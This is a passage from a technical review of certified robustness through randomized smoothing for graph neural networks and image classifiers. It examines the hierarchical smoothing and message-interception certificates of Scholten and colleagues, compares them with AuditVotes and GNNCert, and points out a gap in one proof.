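The extra column can also make the guarantee weaker than necessary. A classifier that ignores the column gives the same answer whatever the column contains, but the proof does not use this fact. In *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) showed that using such knowledge can strengthen certificates for models whose predictions stay the same under changes such as rotating the input.

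For example, suppose each entity is a single bit, p is 0.8, and the noise replaces a selected bit with a coin flip. The label probability is 0.68 before the attacker changes one bit. The hierarchical bound is then 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48, which is below 0.5, so it gives no certificate. If the classifier ignores the column, though, all that matters is the bit's value, which is the clean one in 60% of clean copies and 40% of attacked copies. The label probability after the attack is therefore at least 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.60/0.40 = 0.52, so the prediction is safe even though the hierarchical bound fails to certify it.

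The loss is negligible when entities have many features. For example, to restore 40 deleted words, the noise would have to flip exactly those 40 zeros, each with a probability of about 1%. With Gaussian noise there is no loss, because the probability of restoring a pixel's exact clean value is zero.

The guarantee also applies only to attackers who stay within r and ε. Some recent attacks use generative models to produce altered images without any such limit. Scholten and colleagues consider these attacks outside the scope of their method, as they are for other certificates that assume a fixed threat model.

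## How much accuracy do the guarantees cost, and how strong is the evidence?

On small citation graphs, the 2022 method reduces accuracy only slightly if the attacker cannot alter the target node. A smoothed network classified 79% of the test papers in Cora-ML correctly, compared with about 80% for an unsmoothed one. On a much larger graph, however, the smoothed network classified only 53% correctly. Scholten and colleagues found that the 2023 method offers a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than noise or ablation alone. They published the certified accuracies only as plots, so it is hard to say exactly how large the gain is.

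### The 2022 experiments

Scholten and colleagues used three citation graphs: Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, which has 19,717 papers. The networks predicted each paper's topic from its words and citations. The researchers used 20 labelled papers per class for training and validation, tested on another 10% of papers, and averaged the results over five random splits.

In the usual set-up for such graphs, the test papers are in the graph during training, with their labels hidden. Scholten and colleagues object that this makes robustness too easy to achieve. A simple network that processes each paper separately could memorize a graph network's prediction for every paper, making it both accurate and immune to attacks through neighbours. The researchers therefore added the test papers only after training.

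The network that reached 79% used p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, close to the values in the earlier worked example. With these settings, no certificate can cover more than six attacked nodes if each is two hops away and connected by a single path, or more than four if they are direct neighbours. The 80% figure for an unsmoothed network comes from the 2023 paper, which uses the same set-up.

Ablation at this rate hides the target's own words in 79% of copies. To keep that information, Scholten and colleagues added a skip-connection. The network processes the unaltered features a second time without any edges, and adds the result to the one from the altered graph. This improved the trade-off but removed the guarantee against an attacker who controls the target, because the target's unaltered features now always feed into the prediction. They suggest protecting those features separately, for example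 with Gaussian noise.

The skip-connection also makes the 79% harder to interpret. A network that used only the target's own words would be immune to attacks on other nodes, but Scholten and colleagues do not report its accuracy. If it were 75%, for example, most of the certified accuracy would have little to do with message interception.

To find the best mix of deletion and ablation, Scholten and colleagues tested 1,000 random settings for each option, without the skip-connection. Using both was best on Cora-ML and Citeseer, while edge deletion alone was best on PubMed. These comparisons assume that the attacker controls nodes two hops away, an assumption that favours edge deletion.

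They also compared four architectures. The two attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, had the best trade-offs. The standard graph convolutional network did worse, possibly because it scales messages by the number of neighbours, which changes when edges disappear. Ablating less during training than at test time also helped. The network with 79% accuracy was trained with p_a = 0.6 and almost no edge deletion.

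### Removing edges beforehand

A graph with fewer edges has fewer paths for an attacker's messages. Scholten and colleagues tested this with GDC, a preprocessing method that reduced the number of edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606, counting each direction separately. Accuracy was 80% with or without GDC, but they could certify significantly more predictions on the sparser graph.

A small change in the edges can change the bound a lot. In this experiment p_d was 0.31 and p_a was 0.71, so an attacked node with two separate two-step paths to the target contributes 0.21 to the calculation of Δ. Removing one path lowers this to 0.14 and raises the ceiling from two such nodes to four. A more drastic change, removing edges until every test paper's receptive field was a tree, lowered accuracy from 79% to 77%.

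The certificate is valid only if the attack comes after the sparsification and cannot influence it. With GDC this is a mild assumption, because GDC uses only the edges and the attacker can change only features. The assumption would matter much more for a method that removes edges between papers with dissimilar words, since an attacker could rewrite a paper to keep its edges.

### A larger graph

The only large graph in the 2022 paper is ogbn-arxiv, with 169,343 papers and 40 classes. A smoothed convolutional network with a skip-connection reached 53% accuracy at p_d = 0.3 and p_a = 0.8. Scholten and colleagues present this as a weakness and call for architectures and training methods better suited to smoothing. They tested only 100 papers, so the margin of error is about ten points either way. They also give no unsmoothed accuracy for comparison.

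The three main graphs are small and sparse, averaging three to six neighbours per paper. In a denser graph, an attacked node two hops away may have many paths to the target. With five separate paths and the settings of the 79% network, such a node contributes 0.198, almost as much as the target's 0.206. Edge deletion then has almost no effect, and the ceiling falls from six nodes to three. Removing edges beforehand could help, but Scholten and colleagues tested this only on Cora-ML.

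### The comparison with the 2020 certificate

Scholten and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than those of the 2020 certificate by Bojchevski and colleagues, which covers attacks that change up to a set number of attributes across the whole graph. To compare the two, they divided that number by the attributes per node. In a graph whose nodes are papers with 2,879 attributes each, ten deletions therefore count as about 0.003 papers. They call this a naive baseline and defend it by saying that no earlier certificate covered attackers who control whole nodes.

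The division is stricter than necessary, because the comparison concerned deleted words and an attacker can delete only the words a paper contains, which are a small fraction of the 2,879. But ten deletions would rarely remove every word in a paper, so the 2020 certificate is probably still nearly useless against this attacker.

But the comparison would be different for an attacker who deletes one word from each of ten papers. On Cora-ML, this attack is within the average limit of the 2020 certificate, but under the 2022 method it counts as ten attacked nodes, which is more than that method can certify at the settings used here. The experiment therefore shows that the new method covers a different attacker, not that it is stronger in general.

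The difference in speed is also smaller than it first appears. On Cora-ML, the 2022 method took 17 seconds for 2,000 random copies, plus 8 seconds to prepare the graph. The 2020 method took up to 25 minutes, but for a million copies, so it spent less time on each one. Extra copies do little for the 2022 method because they cannot raise its ceiling. In the 2023 experiments, both methods used 10,000 copies for certification, and an average run, including the training of five models, took 1.5 hours with the 2020 noise and 0.92 hours with node ablation.

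### The 2023 experiments

The comparison in the 2023 paper is fairer because all the methods face the same attacker. For graphs, Scholten and colleagues tested attention networks on Cora-ML against an attacker who can delete up to 40 words from one paper (r = 1, r_d = 40). The baselines were the 2020 noise and the 2022 method with node ablation only. The main experiment had no skip-connection, so its guarantee also covers attacks on the target.

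For images, they used CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet50, a standard image network that reaches 94% accuracy without smoothing. They certified 1,000 test images against an attacker who can change three pixels by a total of 0.35 (r = 3, ε = 0.35). Such an attacker can move one colour value by 89 of its 255 steps, or all nine values in the three pixels by about 30 steps each. They compared their method with Gaussian noise and with Levine and Feizi's ablation.

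On both datasets, the noise baselines had higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy than the ablation baselines. Part of the reason is how much each method must delete or hide to certify a prediction. If the noise only deletes words and a label has 95% of the vote, certifying it against 40 deletions with two classes requires deleting at least 94% of the words in the entire graph. Settings with less noise keep the network accurate but certify few predictions. Ablation has to hide each paper in more than half of the copies to certify against an attack on even one paper, and each pixel in at least 79% of the copies to certify against an attack on three pixels.

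Hierarchical smoothing extended the Pareto front: some of its settings offered combinations of clean and certified accuracy that neither baseline could match, including some with p = 0.81 on Cora-ML and p = 0.85 on CIFAR10. Scholten and colleagues found similar results for several other attack limits, including added words, two attacked papers, and two or four attacked pixels. The advantage was greatest when the attacker could change few entities but change them a lot. When the attacker can reach every entity, the method has no advantage over ordinary noise.

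They also tested the extra column that marks which entities received noise. For some attackers on Cora-ML, networks had a better trade-off when they could read this column, so it is useful for more than simplifying the proof.

### Did the new method get more chances?

A Pareto front shows only the settings that turned out well, so a method tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. On Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues ran 1,000 settings for each of the three methods, explicitly to give them all the same chance of outliers. Each result was an average over five data splits, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 percentage points, so small differences between individual points on the fronts mean little.

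On CIFAR10, Scholten and colleagues tested 1,000 settings for hierarchical smoothing, 100 for Gaussian noise and 50 for ablation, and trained only one network per setting. The imbalance is partly unavoidable because the new method has two parameters and each baseline has one. The hierarchical search combined 50 selection probabilities with 20 noise levels, so each baseline was tested with at least as many values of its own parameter.

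The contribution of luck can be roughly estimated. If all settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of 1,000 would score about 3.2 standard errors above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 50 about 2.2. With 1,000 test images, a standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the extra attempts would add about 1.5 points at most, although variation between training runs could increase this. Luck might therefore explain a narrow gap between the fronts, but not a large one.

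A defender also has to choose a setting before knowing how well it will work on new data. Scholten and colleagues say they searched so widely to show where the new method can be better, and that finding a good setting in practice would take far fewer runs. They leave efficient search methods to other research. They also say the certificates are statistically valid only if the defender fixes the confidence level and the number of random copies in advance.

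### Newer work on the same trade-off

More recent research has tried to recover the accuracy that smoothing loses. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repair each noisy graph before the network classifies it. They compare the words in papers, remove edges between dissimilar papers and add edges between similar ones. Their method mostly builds on the 2020 certificate and covers added or deleted edges, not changed features. *AuditVotes* does not cite the 2022 or 2023 method and includes no direct comparison with either.

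It does compare noise with GNNCert, a 2024 certificate that, like *AGNNCert*, takes a vote over subgraphs. The table shows results on Cora-ML. The guarantees for the 2020 noise cover only deleted edges, while those for GNNCert also cover added ones.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 7 edges | Certified accuracy, 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert, 20 subgraphs | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.7% |
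| GNNCert with repair | 77.0% | 74.2% | 6.9% |
| 2020 noise | 78.1% | 59.6% | 54.9% |
| 2020 noise with repair | 79.3% | 68.5% | 66.0% |

GNNCert collapses at ten edge changes because they can alter half of its 20 votes. Repairing the graphs improves both methods, and the certificates remain valid because the repair step becomes part of the base classifier.

The largest gains are for added edges, but they are less impressive than they look. To certify against these, Lai and colleagues add each missing edge with probability 0.2, which gives every paper in Cora-ML about 560 false neighbours. Without repair, accuracy falls to 14%, no better than guessing among seven classes. With repair, accuracy is 75.0%, and certified accuracy against 20 added edges is 71.2%. On PubMed both figures are 80.0%. Since 20 false edges make so little difference, the network is probably relying mainly on the papers'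 words, which the attackers in the two Scholten papers can change.

The repair step would also invalidate the 2022 certificate, because an attacker who rewrites a paper could then create new paths to the target. Hierarchical smoothing makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so a defender could in principle combine it with the repair step.

Lai and colleagues also discard votes in which the network is not confident. They present a proof that certificates remain valid with any such filter, but the proof has a gap because it treats the distribution of the remaining copies as unchanged by the filter.

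For example, suppose the noise deletes existing edges with probability 0.6 and adds missing ones with probability 0.01. The network predicts class A when a certain edge is present and class B otherwise. The edge survives in 40% of the noisy copies of the clean graph. If the filter keeps all the votes for A but only a tenth of those for B, A has 40 of every 46 remaining votes, or 87%. The 2020 calculation would certify this prediction against one deleted edge. But if the attacker deletes that edge, the noise adds it back in only 1% of copies, and A's share of the remaining votes falls to 9%.

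The proof for images contains the same mistake. The filter's results, including a rise in certified accuracy on CIFAR10 from 26% to 54% at radius 0.7, are therefore not valid certificates as they stand. Counting the discarded copies as votes for neither class would fix the problem but reduce the gain. The results in the table do not use the filter.

Certificates based on dividing the graph also work on datasets much larger than ogbn-arxiv. Lai and colleagues ran *AGNNCert* on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, where it had 84.2% clean accuracy and 83.4% certified accuracy against 20 changed edges. The task and the attacker differ from those in the 2022 experiment, so the gap between 84% and 53% does not measure how much message interception lowers accuracy. But the Amazon result does show that a model can have a certificate on a very large graph and still be accurate.
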